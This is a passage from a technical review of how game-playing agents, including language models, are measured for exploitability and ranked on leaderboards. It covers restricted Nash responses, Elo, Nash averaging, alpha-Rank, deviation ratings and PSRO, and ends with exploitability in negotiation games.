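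Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, had trained only against a copy of itself. Lanctot and colleagues report its aggregate score as +8.10, which comes from adding the worst loss instead of subtracting it; Hennes and colleagues give the correct score, −9.1. The agent seems to have learned to play almost at random. Its worst loss was 8.6, no higher than the 9.3 measured for uniformly random play in the same test. No opponent can exploit uniformly random play, so that 9.3 is due to chance, since the largest of 43 noisy results is usually above zero.

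### Why the worst loss understates exploitability

Apart from such noise, the worst loss is only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, as any opponent's winnings are, and none of the 43 programs was designed to beat the agent being tested. Lanctot and colleagues checked how loose the bound is by training eight attackers against each program, using two learning methods and four memory lengths. The best attacker won an average of 420.3 points a match, while the worst loss within the pool averaged 316.1, or 75% as much. The trained attackers' winnings are also only lower bounds.

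The gap is far larger for the Chinchilla agent. It always counters the move that the model rates most likely, so its play has no randomness. Anyone with a copy of the model and the prompt can compute its next move from the record and win all 1,000 rounds. Its exploitability is the maximum possible, 1,000 points a match, although no program in the pool won more than 45.8.

Another problem is that an agent trained on the pool may do worse against unfamiliar opponents. The neural network in the table practised against a copy of itself and the same 43 programs that later tested it. In a separate experiment, a similar network won about 220 points a match when it trained and played against the full pool, but 120 to 130 when it trained on 33 programs and played the other ten.

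More recent language models do better against opponents that adapt. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, matched four models with 15 programs over 300 rounds and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. Eight of the programs looked for patterns in their opponent's moves and countered them. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won slightly more often. But these programs always play the counter to the move they predict, so a player who worked out what they were tracking could have beaten them nearly every time.

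Wang and colleagues also searched for short programs that reproduce each player's choices. The programs that fit the language models' choices predict the opponent's moves from its past moves, without accounting for the opponent doing the same to them. If this description of the models is correct, an opponent should be able to mislead them with decoy moves. The experiment didn't include an opponent that deliberately did this.

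A model can avoid the risk by not adapting. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested a prompting method that makes a model's choices follow set probabilities. The model's average score stayed near zero against ten strong pattern-seeking programs. The programs could read the full record of the match but the model could not, so it had no memory for them to manipulate. However, a model that doesn't adapt gives up profit against weak opponents.

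### Putting a price on exploitability

An agent can usefully compromise between playing safe and maximizing profit. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposed setting a limit $\varepsilon$ and choosing the most profitable strategy that can lose at most $\varepsilon$ relative to a safe value. The later *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) is stricter and describes safe exploitation as winning extra while still guaranteeing the full game value on average.

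Finding McCracken and Bowling's strategies directly was impractical in anything much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), found a way to get them from an ordinary equilibrium solver. Suppose the agent has a model $\sigma$ of its opponent and doesn't fully trust it. They change the game so that the opponent must follow $\sigma$ with probability $p$ and can play freely otherwise. The agent's equilibrium strategy in the changed game is the restricted Nash response:

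$$\max_{\pi_1}\Big[\,p\,u_1(\pi_1, \sigma) + (1-p)\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)\Big].$$

The minimum equals $v_1^* - \varepsilon_1(\pi_1)$, so this is the same as maximising

$$p\,u_1(\pi_1, \sigma) - (1-p)\,\varepsilon_1(\pi_1).$$

$p$ therefore determines how much exploitability counts against a strategy's score. No strategy with the same or lower exploitability can earn more against the model, because that strategy would have scored higher.

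Rock-paper-scissors again makes the trade-off easy to see. If the model says that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the solutions are:

| $p$ | Agent's strategy | Profit if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

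The middle strategy earns two thirds of the available profit with one third of the exploitability. Choosing randomly between the other two strategies gives a worse trade-off. For example, playing paper with probability 2/3 and randomising evenly otherwise also earns 1/6 but has an exploitability of 2/3.

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the curve of profit against exploitability runs from equilibrium to the best response to the model. In this example, the curve has two straight segments, the first four times as steep as the second. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found smoother curves that also rose steeply at first and then flattened. Backing off slightly from the full best response therefore removed most of the exploitability and gave up little profit.

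They then tested how much worse a counter-strategy does when its model of the opponent is wrong. For each of seven poker programs, they built a model, mostly from about five million observed hands, and computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response to it. They chose $p$ so that the restricted Nash response had an exploitability of about 10 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Every counter-strategy then played all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. The table shows the results for three of the targets, in bb/100.

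| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: average of all eight | Restricted: against target | Restricted: average of all eight | Near-equilibrium program against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 13.7 | −12.9 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| A80 | 104.8 | −14.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| S1399 | 11.8 | −1.1 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The best responses won heavily against their targets but lost to most of the other opponents. The restricted responses kept much of the profit against PsOpti4 and S1399, kept less against A80, and still won on average. The near-equilibrium program averaged 5.6 against the same opponents, so the restricted responses were mainly useful against their targets. The exploitability figures come from a simplified version of the game, and exploitability in the full game could be higher, as later measurements of abstraction-based programs showed.

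These strategies can also be combined into an adaptive agent. Johanson and colleagues gave one agent four best responses and another four restricted responses, and each agent switched among its four based on its results during 1,000-hand matches. Against two competition programs that neither agent was designed to counter, the agent with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the agent with best responses did badly.

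### Raising p only on evidence

A fixed $p$ doesn't reflect how much the agent has learned about its opponent. Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009), addressed this by letting the probability vary from one information state to another. In July 2026, Li and Huang published a method that starts at equilibrium, with $p = 0$, and raises $p$ during the match. In a match of 800 hands of Leduc poker, it reviews its strategy after hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640:

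1. It groups similar decisions, 12 groups in all, and counts the opponent's actions in each. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when a confidence interval, valid however often the agent checks it, lies more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
2. It builds a model of the opponent from the confirmed differences alone, using the end of each interval nearest to equilibrium. The model therefore tends to understate the opponent's faults.
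3. It computes a restricted response to the model at the current $p$, then tries up to two higher values.
4. It computes an exact best response to each candidate strategy and rejects any whose exploitability is above a set budget $\varepsilon_{\max}$. If the current $p$ is now over the budget, it steps down.

Since every strategy it plays has passed the last step, the expected result of each hand satisfies

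$$u_1(\pi_1^{(t)}, \pi_2) \ge v_1^* - \varepsilon_{\max}$$

for any opponent strategy $\pi_2$, apart from a small solver error. This holds even for an opponent who has studied the method and knows the agent's whole record. It also avoids searching through billions of possible histories. A decoy can change which strategy the agent selects, but every strategy it can select is within the budget. A wrong model can cost profit without breaking the limit.

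Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted Leduc opponents. Half of the opponents made one or two isolated blunders, and the other half made small errors at almost every decision. The budget was 0.15 chips per hand. They measured gains relative to equilibrium play, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
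|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Full best response, only after test bets pay off | 0.034 | 11 | not computed |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, rising $p$ | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The paper emphasises that the new method gains 6.2 times as much as the method that waits for test bets to pay off, but the latter is a weak baseline. The fixed $p$ of 0.5 did nearly as well and also happened to stay within the budget, so raising $p$ gradually added little here. The check before play is more valuable, because a fixed $p$ of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248 in a related test, and the fixed-$p$ method has no safeguard to prevent that.

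The check helped most against an opponent that played with an obvious fault as a decoy, then switched to a best response once the agent started to exploit it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match. The same system without a budget lost 1.25 chips per hand, with expected losses of up to 3.24 on individual hands.

Safety made the agent slow to profit, and it captured only 18% of what a best response would have won. Small faults took a long time to confirm. With a detector suited to long matches, the agent found an exploitable fault in 1 of the 12 slightly flawed opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth about 1.3 chips per hand to a best response, but the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely. The method also needs an exact best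 response to every candidate, which takes milliseconds to compute in Leduc but is infeasible in no-limit hold'em or a conversation with a language model.

### Reporting profit and loss separately

An agent's return from weak opponents can hide a severe weakness. Hennes and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write rock-paper-scissors programs with and without a description of the opponents they needed to beat. The returns were almost the same, 130.2 with the description and 135.3 without it, but the worst loss was 66.7 with the description and 614.2 without it. Worst loss alone is also a poor measure, because it ranks random play above every other program in the pool.

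Combining the two scores also loses information. HALBOT, a competition entry, and one of the low-regret learners have similar aggregate scores, 36.2 and 40.8, but suit very different opponents. HALBOT wins 212.4 points on average and loses 176.2 at worst, while the learner wins 62.7 on average and loses 22.0 at worst.

With separate figures, a user can apply their own forecast of who the agent will meet. Hennes and colleagues also tested code written by a language model in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. Against two very weak opponents, one that always calls and one that always folds, the code won an average of 76.2 points a match, compared with 59.8 for an equilibrium strategy. Against the equilibrium strategy itself, it lost 4.4. If a share $s$ of opponents play the equilibrium strategy and the rest are weak, the code is the better choice when

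$$(1-s)(76.2 - 59.8) > 4.4\,s,$$

which is true for any $s$ below about 79%.

That calculation depends on which opponent the loss is measured against. The code estimates how often its opponent folds and uses that estimate to decide how often to bluff, and an equilibrium player doesn't try to mislead it. If an attacker trained over whole matches could win 50 points instead of 4.4, the limit on $s$ would fall to about 25%.

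## Ranking agents from a table of match results

Someone who can forecast how often an agent will face each opponent can weight its results accordingly. People who run public leaderboards usually have no such forecast, so they must rank agents from a table of average results between every pair. The ranking method can determine which agent comes first, and with some methods, adding a copy of one agent can move another up or down.

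### One number per agent

Elo, a system designed for chess, gives each agent $i$ a rating $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}.$$

After each game the ratings move towards the result:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\,(S_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost, and $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same prediction formula but fits all the games at once, so their order doesn't matter. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind a large public leaderboard of language models, fits this model, and so does the chess board of Kaggle's Game Arena. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had every pair of models play 40 games of chess and set the lowest rating, DeepSeek V3.2's, to zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1,325, and o3 was third with 1,009. By the formula, a gap of 316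 points means that Gemini should score about 86% against o3.

Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, and differences must add up to zero around any loop of three agents. Let $L_{ij}$ be the natural logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$. Elo can fit a table exactly only if, for every three agents,

$$L_{ij} + L_{jk} + L_{ki} = 0.$$

Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 90% of the time. The log-odds of each win are about 2.2, and the sum around the cycle is 6.6. Elo gives all three the same rating, so it predicts an even game for every pairing.

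In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found the same failure among real Go programs. They fitted ratings to seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one with a value network and the other with a policy network.

| Match | Actual | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
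| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo favoured the wrong agent in two of the three matches. The extended version gives each agent two more numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and adds $x_i y_j - y_i x_j$ to the rating difference. With that term, it can predict that A is likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Its predictions are better, but it doesn't determine which agent should rank first, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate it by adding copies of agents.

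### What a copy does to the averages

In a table of results for rock, paper and scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each agent averages zero. A second scissors player that plays exactly like the first is then added to the table.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Scissors (copy) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
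| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Scissors (copy)** | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rock now leads and paper is last, although nobody has changed how they play.

Elo has the same problem. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that fitting Elo ratings makes each agent's predicted total of wins equal its actual total, so the ratings depend only on totals. If the two scissors players draw with each other and a draw counts as half a win, rock's rating rises to about +92 and paper's falls to about −92. The formula then predicts that rock beats paper 74% of the time, though rock always loses to paper.

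Duplicates can distort ratings even when nobody cheats, because companies release several versions of a model at once and collections of test questions overlap. In Game Arena's poker event, much of Grok 4's profit came from GPT-5 mini, so a second copy of GPT-5 mini would have raised Grok 4's average. A rating method is clone-invariant if adding copies of an agent or task leaves all ratings unchanged, which is not true of averages or Elo.

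### Total winnings or repeated elimination

The Annual Computer Poker Competition chose winners by two rules. Total bankroll ranked programs by their total winnings against the whole field. Instant run-off removed the program with the lowest winnings, recalculated the remaining programs' winnings without it, and repeated this until one program was left. Teams could enter a different program for each rule, which is why the earlier tables list both Hyperborean.TBR and Hyperborean.IRO.

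An invented field of three shows how the rules can disagree. The numbers are in big blinds per 100 hands.

| | Safe | Hunter | Weak | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0 | +5 | +10 | +7.5 |
| **Hunter** | −5 | 0 | +40 | +17.5 |
| **Weak** | −10 | −40 | 0 | −25 |

Hunter wins on total winnings because it takes so much from Weak. Under elimination, Weak goes out first, and then Safe beats Hunter. Something like this happened in limit hold'em in 2010. PULPO won on total winnings, but Rockhopper, which had a small edge over PULPO, won the run-off.

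Elimination stops a very weak entrant from deciding the winner, but it isn't clone-invariant either. In the table with two scissors players, paper has the lowest total and is eliminated first. Rock then beats everyone left and wins outright, even though no move in the game is better than another. Winning the run-off also doesn't show that a program is hard to exploit. Rockhopper won it but was more than twice as exploitable as either Hyperborean program.

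### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues turn the table itself into a game. Two imaginary players each pick an agent from the pool, and the payoff is that agent's average result against the other's choice. Each player may also randomise, which amounts to sending a team of agents in set proportions. Let $A_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s result against agent $j$, either as a score or as the logarithm of its odds of winning. The method finds an equilibrium mix $p^*$ of this game and rates each agent by its average result against that mix:

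$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j.$$

A game can have several equilibria, so the method takes the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

For rock, paper and scissors the mix is one third each, and every agent's rating is zero. With the second scissors player, any division of the scissors' third between the two copies is still an equilibrium. Maximum entropy gives each copy one sixth. Rock's rating is then

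$$0\cdot\tfrac13 - 1\cdot\tfrac13 + 1\cdot\tfrac16 + 1\cdot\tfrac16 = 0,$$

as before, and the others also stay at zero.

In the poker example, Safe beats both opponents, so all the weight goes to Safe. The ratings are 0 for Safe, −5 for Hunter and −10 for Weak. Hunter's large profit from Weak no longer counts, because Weak has zero weight.

The method also works on a table of agents and tasks, with one imaginary player choosing the agent and the other choosing the task. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. They found that a human player tied for first with the best programs, and took this as a sign that the standard set of games favours programs. Researchers have also used the equilibrium mix to choose test opponents. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), which trained teams of simulated footballers, started from ten teams and kept the three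 that received weight in the mix. Those three had non-transitive results against one another.

Nash averaging doesn't measure exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock gets a rating of zero, the highest possible, although an opponent who plays paper beats it every time. An agent that plays each move a third of the time would also get zero. As in the poker benchmark, playing moves at the wrong frequencies doesn't lower an agent's average result against an equilibrium opponent.

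### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks agents using a model of evolution instead of an equilibrium. It starts from a population whose members all use the same agent. Very rarely, one member switches to a different agent. Members tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the new agent either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next switch. An agent's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. The parameter α sets how strongly success affects copying. The method can handle many players and unequal roles by using one population for each player in the game. It also avoids computing a Nash equilibrium, which can be intractable outside two-player zero-sum games.

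In rock-paper-scissors, scissors replaces paper, rock replaces scissors and paper replaces rock, so each makes up the population a third of the time. The method isn't clone-invariant, which means that adding a copy of one agent can change the shares of the others. Suppose α is large enough that a newcomer always takes over if it beats the current agent and never does if it loses. With two scissors players in the pool, a paper population meets a scissors newcomer twice as often, so it lasts half as long. Rock's share rises to two fifths, paper's falls to one fifth, and the two scissors players share the remaining two fifths.

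### Prompts, kings and rebels

In leaderboards for language models, each comparison involves a prompt as well as two models. On LMArena, people submit a prompt, see two models' answers and vote for one. The ratings therefore depend on which prompts people send, and a thousand similar coding questions count a thousand times.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, set this up as a game with three imaginary players. One picks a prompt, one picks a "king" model and one picks a "rebel" model to challenge it. If a judge scores the king's answer against the rebel's at $u$, between −1 and 1, the payoffs are:

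- **King:** $u$.
- **Rebel:** $-u$, or −1 if it picked the same model as the king.
- **Prompt:** $|u|$, so it earns more from prompts that separate the two models.

The penalty for copying the king prevents an equilibrium in which both sides always choose the same model and the prompt makes no difference.

At an equilibrium of this game, a model's rating is what the king player would gain by switching to it:

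$$r(a) = u_{\text{king}}(a, x_{\text{others}}) - u_{\text{king}}(x),$$

where $x$ is the equilibrium. No switch can be profitable at an equilibrium, so the best possible rating is zero.

A three-player game can have many equilibria that give different ratings, so the method has to select one. Liu and colleagues begin with players who choose almost at random and gradually make them more sensitive to payoffs, following the equilibrium as it changes. Copies of an action can affect this starting point. If action A has one version and action B has nine, choosing evenly among the ten puts 90% of the weight on B. The paper therefore introduces a measure of entropy that treats actions with identical payoffs as one action, so A and B each start with half.

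One test of the method used 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Adding 250 copies of prompts on which Gemini did badly moved it well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 copies. The ranking of the models means little, because they are old and the top-ranked one was also the judge, but the comparison of the two ranking methods doesn't depend on the judge being fair.

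### What happens when developers chase the rating

Liu and colleagues also simulated how a rating might steer development. Each simulated model had a level in each of several independent skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of skills. At every step, they added a new model with whatever improvements would give it the highest rating. In one version the prompts stayed fixed, while in another they also added the best of 64 random candidate prompts at every step. With Elo, the best prompt was the one that separated pairs of models most on average. With equilibrium ratings, it was the prompt that itself had the highest rating.

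Over 32 runs, chasing Elo steadily narrowed the models' skills, and adding prompts made this worse. Chasing equilibrium ratings kept the skills broad. A model's average result is

$$\bar p \cdot (m - \bar m),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prompt, $m$ the model's skills and $\bar m$ the average model's. If 60% of the average prompt tests coding and 40% tests writing, a unit of improvement in coding adds 0.6 and a unit in writing adds 0.4. The best investment is always coding, however good the models already are at it. At equilibrium, by contrast, a prompt receives weight only if it separates the leading models. Once they are all good at coding, prompts about writing separate them better, and improvement in writing starts to pay.

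The simulation shows how this narrowing could happen, but it doesn't measure how much has happened. It assumes that every skill takes the same effort to improve and that developers care only about the rating. Real developers also have customers, who notice if a model writes badly.

### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose one Nash equilibrium. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from known probabilities $\sigma$. Before the draw, each player can either accept whatever comes up or commit to one fixed action. It is an equilibrium if nobody gains by committing. Player $p$'s gain from committing to action $a'$ is

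$$\delta_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big],$$

where $G_p$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-p}$ the other players' actions. These gains become the ratings. To find them, the method solves a series of linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

1. Find the probabilities $\sigma$ that make the largest gain, over all players and actions, as small as possible.
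2. Identify the actions whose gains cannot go below that level. Record the level as their rating and fix it.
3. Minimise the largest gain among the remaining actions, keeping the fixed ones where they are.
4. Repeat until every action has a rating. Each round fixes at least one, so the number of rounds is at most the number of actions.

In the poker example, the largest gain cannot be negative, and it is zero only if both sides always pick Safe, so Safe's rating is 0. The next round gives Hunter −5 and the last gives Weak −10, the same as Nash averaging. In rock-paper-scissors, a single round gives every action a rating of 0.

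Different probabilities $\sigma$ may produce the same gains, but the gains are unique, so there is no need to choose an equilibrium. Copying an action adds a constraint identical to an existing one, so the ratings stay the same. Adding an agent that mixes existing strategies also leaves their ratings unchanged, and the new agent's rating is the matching mixture of theirs. Marris and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalises both players for making the same move. Simple averages rank always-rock first of four entries and the equilibrium mix third. Deviation ratings rate all four equally, although Marris and colleagues remark that the equilibrium mix is the only unexploitable entry and arguably should come first.

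When applied to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 kinds of task, the method ranked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro joint first. Each was strong on a different kind of task, so the tie is fair, but it won't help a buyer who mainly needs a model for one of those four kinds of task.

### How Kaggle rates Werewolf

Game Arena's Werewolf board uses an equilibrium rating. Kelly announced it in February 2026 with results from 22 January. In Werewolf, two secret werewolves play against six villagers, including a Seer, who can investigate players, and a Doctor, who can protect them. A model's chance of winning depends on its role. When one model played all eight seats under the final rules, the villagers won 56.7% of 500 games.

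Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculate the rating as follows:

1. For every model $m$ and role $r$, they take the share of games $v(m, r)$ that the model's side won.
2. They set up a game in which one player picks a role and two others each pick a model. A model player earns the difference in win rates, $v(m_A, r) - v(m_B, r)$ or its negative. The role player earns the size of that difference, so it favours roles that separate the models.
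3. To allow for chance, they treat each win rate as a random quantity and replace the difference with the probability that one model's rate is higher than the other's.
4. They solve for a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from the coordinator's recommendation after seeing it. Out of many, they take the one with maximum entropy.
5. A model's rating is its average result against the pairs of opponent and role drawn from that equilibrium.

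The table compares these ratings with Elo ratings computed from the same 31,472 games.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

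The more elaborate rating gave the same order because these results contained no cycles. Two voting methods also gave that order. The rating does show where a model is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was weak as the Seer.

The highest possible rating is zero, according to the documentation for *polarix*, the Google DeepMind software library behind the rating. Gemini 3 Pro's rating of +0.10% is slightly above that, but its 95% interval, from −0.01% to 0.21%, includes zero.

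The ratings may be small because of step 3. As the paper describes it, this step uses the standard deviation of a single game, $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, which doesn't shrink with more games. Two models that win 60% and 50% of their games in a role would then count as 56 to 44, even after a million games. Using the uncertainty of the average would be more natural and would make the same lead nearly certain.

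The board is also less protected against copies than its method might suggest. Liu and colleagues found that copied prompts could change the ranking when a coarse correlated equilibrium was selected by ordinary maximum entropy, so they designed a different entropy. Game Arena's description mentions only maximum entropy. The win rates in step 1 are also plain averages over games with seven other seats, so giving more of those seats to copies of GPT-5 mini could shift every model's win rates before the equilibrium is calculated.

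### Ratings that change with the pool

Clone invariance applies only to copies of existing agents, so a new agent with a different style can still change other agents' ratings. In a pool of rock and scissors, Nash averaging rates rock 0 and scissors −1. When paper joins, all three are rated 0.

The attack on KataGo illustrates the same point with real players. If a pool contains KataGo, a professional and a beginner, and every game counts as a certain win for the favourite, KataGo rates 0 and the other two rate −1. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to both people. When it joins the pool, KataGo, the professional and the adversary form a cycle and get a third of the weight each, so all three rate 0 and the beginner rates −1/3. KataGo now has the same rating as the professional, although it is still far better at ordinary Go. The original table contained no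 evidence of KataGo's weakness, so no calculation on it could have found that weakness.

Chance can also change a rating a lot. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the equilibrium can jump when the table changes slightly. In their example, agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of games, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 82%, and agents 1 and 3 are almost even. If agent 3 has the slightest edge over agent 1, the three form a cycle and all rate 0. If agent 1 has the edge, it beats both others and gets all the equilibrium's weight. Agent 2's rating, measured in log-odds, then drops from 0 to −1.5, taking it from joint first to clear last, although the agents' average results would hardly change. Telling a 50.1% win rate from 50% takes about 960,000 games.

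Noise can also create false cycles in a small tournament. The full Werewolf data, which covered eight models, had no cycles, but when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 games from it, they found about two cycles per sample.

The ranking also depends on the designers' choices, including which equilibrium they use. In Liu and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro was alone in first place under a Nash equilibrium but tied with two other models under a coarse correlated equilibrium. The designers also choose to reward the prompt player for separating models, which gives little weight to prompts that every good model gets right. A company that wants reliable answers to routine questions may care about those prompts. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes control over the weighting away from the user.

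### Adding trained opponents to the pool

A table can reveal an exploit only if some agent in the pool uses it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in 2017, put such agents there deliberately:

1. Play every pair in the pool and fill in the table.
2. Compute an equilibrium mix of the pool.
3. Train a new agent to beat that mix.
4. Add it to the pool and start again.

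The new agent can use any strategy in the full game, so its winnings measure something the table cannot. If it is an exact best response and the game is symmetric and zero-sum, what it wins is the exploitability of the mix. If it is only a trained approximation, its winnings are a lower bound. Starting from rock alone, the loop goes like this:

| Pool | Equilibrium mix | Best response | Its winnings | Rock's rating |
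|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 | −1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 | 0 |

The loop ends when no new agent can win anything. The mix is then an equilibrium of the full game, not just of the pool.

Training against the whole mix of strategies matters because a program that responds only to the latest one can keep cycling through the same strategies, as Kempinski and colleagues' program did in Colonel Blotto.

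Marris and colleagues ran a simpler loop without trained opponents. They started with eight random strategies per player, repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, and measured how far the pool's equilibrium was from an equilibrium of the full game. Both simple averages and deviation ratings reduced that distance in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did in a general-sum game. This is thin evidence because they used only one game of each kind, but they tested the ratings against the full game instead of against another rating.

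PSRO's guarantee applies to the mix and implies little about any one member, as rock's rating in the last row shows. Rock's own exploitability is 1 throughout. Measuring a particular agent's exploitability requires training an opponent against that agent and then looking at the agent's worst loss, not its rating. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the worst loss equals the exploitability once the pool contains a best response to the agent.

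An opponent trained to exploit one agent needs to play only that agent, so checking one agent doesn't require a new tournament. Adding the opponent to the table requires more matches. In Game Arena's poker event, each pair played 20,000 hands, so an eleventh entrant would need to play 200,000 hands against the other ten, in addition to its training.

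## What exploitability means in negotiation and in games of three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, if an agent gets less than the game value, its opponent gains the difference. The same number therefore measures the agent's loss, the opponent's gain and how far the agent fell short of the result it could have guaranteed. In most negotiations these are different quantities, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

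### What equilibrium no longer guarantees

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game in which two players, Row and Column, each choose a concert. Row prefers Bach, Column prefers Stravinsky, and neither gets anything from going alone. Each cell shows Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
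| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has three equilibria. In one, both players choose Bach and Row's payoff is 4. In another, both choose Stravinsky and Row's payoff is 2. In the third, Row chooses Bach two thirds of the time and Column chooses it one third of the time, which gives Row an average payoff of 4/3 and Column 2/3. Row's payoff differs across the equilibria, so the game has no single value from which to subtract an agent's result.

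Strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. If Row plays Bach and Column plays Stravinsky, each is playing a strategy from an equilibrium, but both get nothing and NashConv is 3. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) points out that in two-player zero-sum games, players can choose their equilibrium strategies independently and still end up in equilibrium.

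The mixed equilibrium also shows how the worst-case guarantee fails. If Column always chooses Stravinsky, Row's equilibrium mix earns only 2/3. Row could have guaranteed itself 4/3 by choosing Bach one third of the time. Column earns 2/3 against Row's equilibrium mix whichever option Column chooses, so it can halve Row's equilibrium payoff without changing its own.

### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, here $10 in whole dollars. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, both get nothing. An easy responder accepts any offer above zero, while a firm one refuses anything below $4.

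The easy responder never has any regret, because refusing an offer could not earn it more. The firm responder has $3 of regret when it turns down an offer of $3. But a self-interested proposer who knows the responder's rule offers the easy responder $1 and keeps $9, while it offers the firm responder $4, because a lower offer would earn the proposer nothing.

A proposer who only wants to do harm can leave either responder with nothing by offering zero, but this costs the proposer the $9 or $6 it could have kept.

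Firmness pays only if proposers know about it. Suppose a share $s$ of proposers offer three dollars regardless, and the rest respond optimally to the responder's rule. The firm responder earns more on average when

$$4(1-s) > 3s + 1(1-s),$$

which is true as long as fewer than half of the proposers are uninformed.

NashConv doesn't distinguish between the two responders. It is zero both when the easy responder meets a proposer who offers $1 and when the firm responder meets a proposer who offers $4. For every possible split, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer offers that split and the responder would refuse anything lower.

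Game theorists often rule out equilibria that rely on threats nobody would want to carry out, which leaves only offers of $0 and $1 here. That argument assumes the responder reconsiders its threat when the offer arrives, but a deployed agent with a fixed rule does not. An opponent who knows the rule should therefore expect the agent to carry out the threat.

### Four measures instead of one

With the agent as player 1, the example leads to four separate measures:

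- **Regret:** $\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) - u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$.
- **Payoff against a self-interested best responder:** $u_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1))$, where $b(\pi_1)$ maximises the opponent's own payoff.
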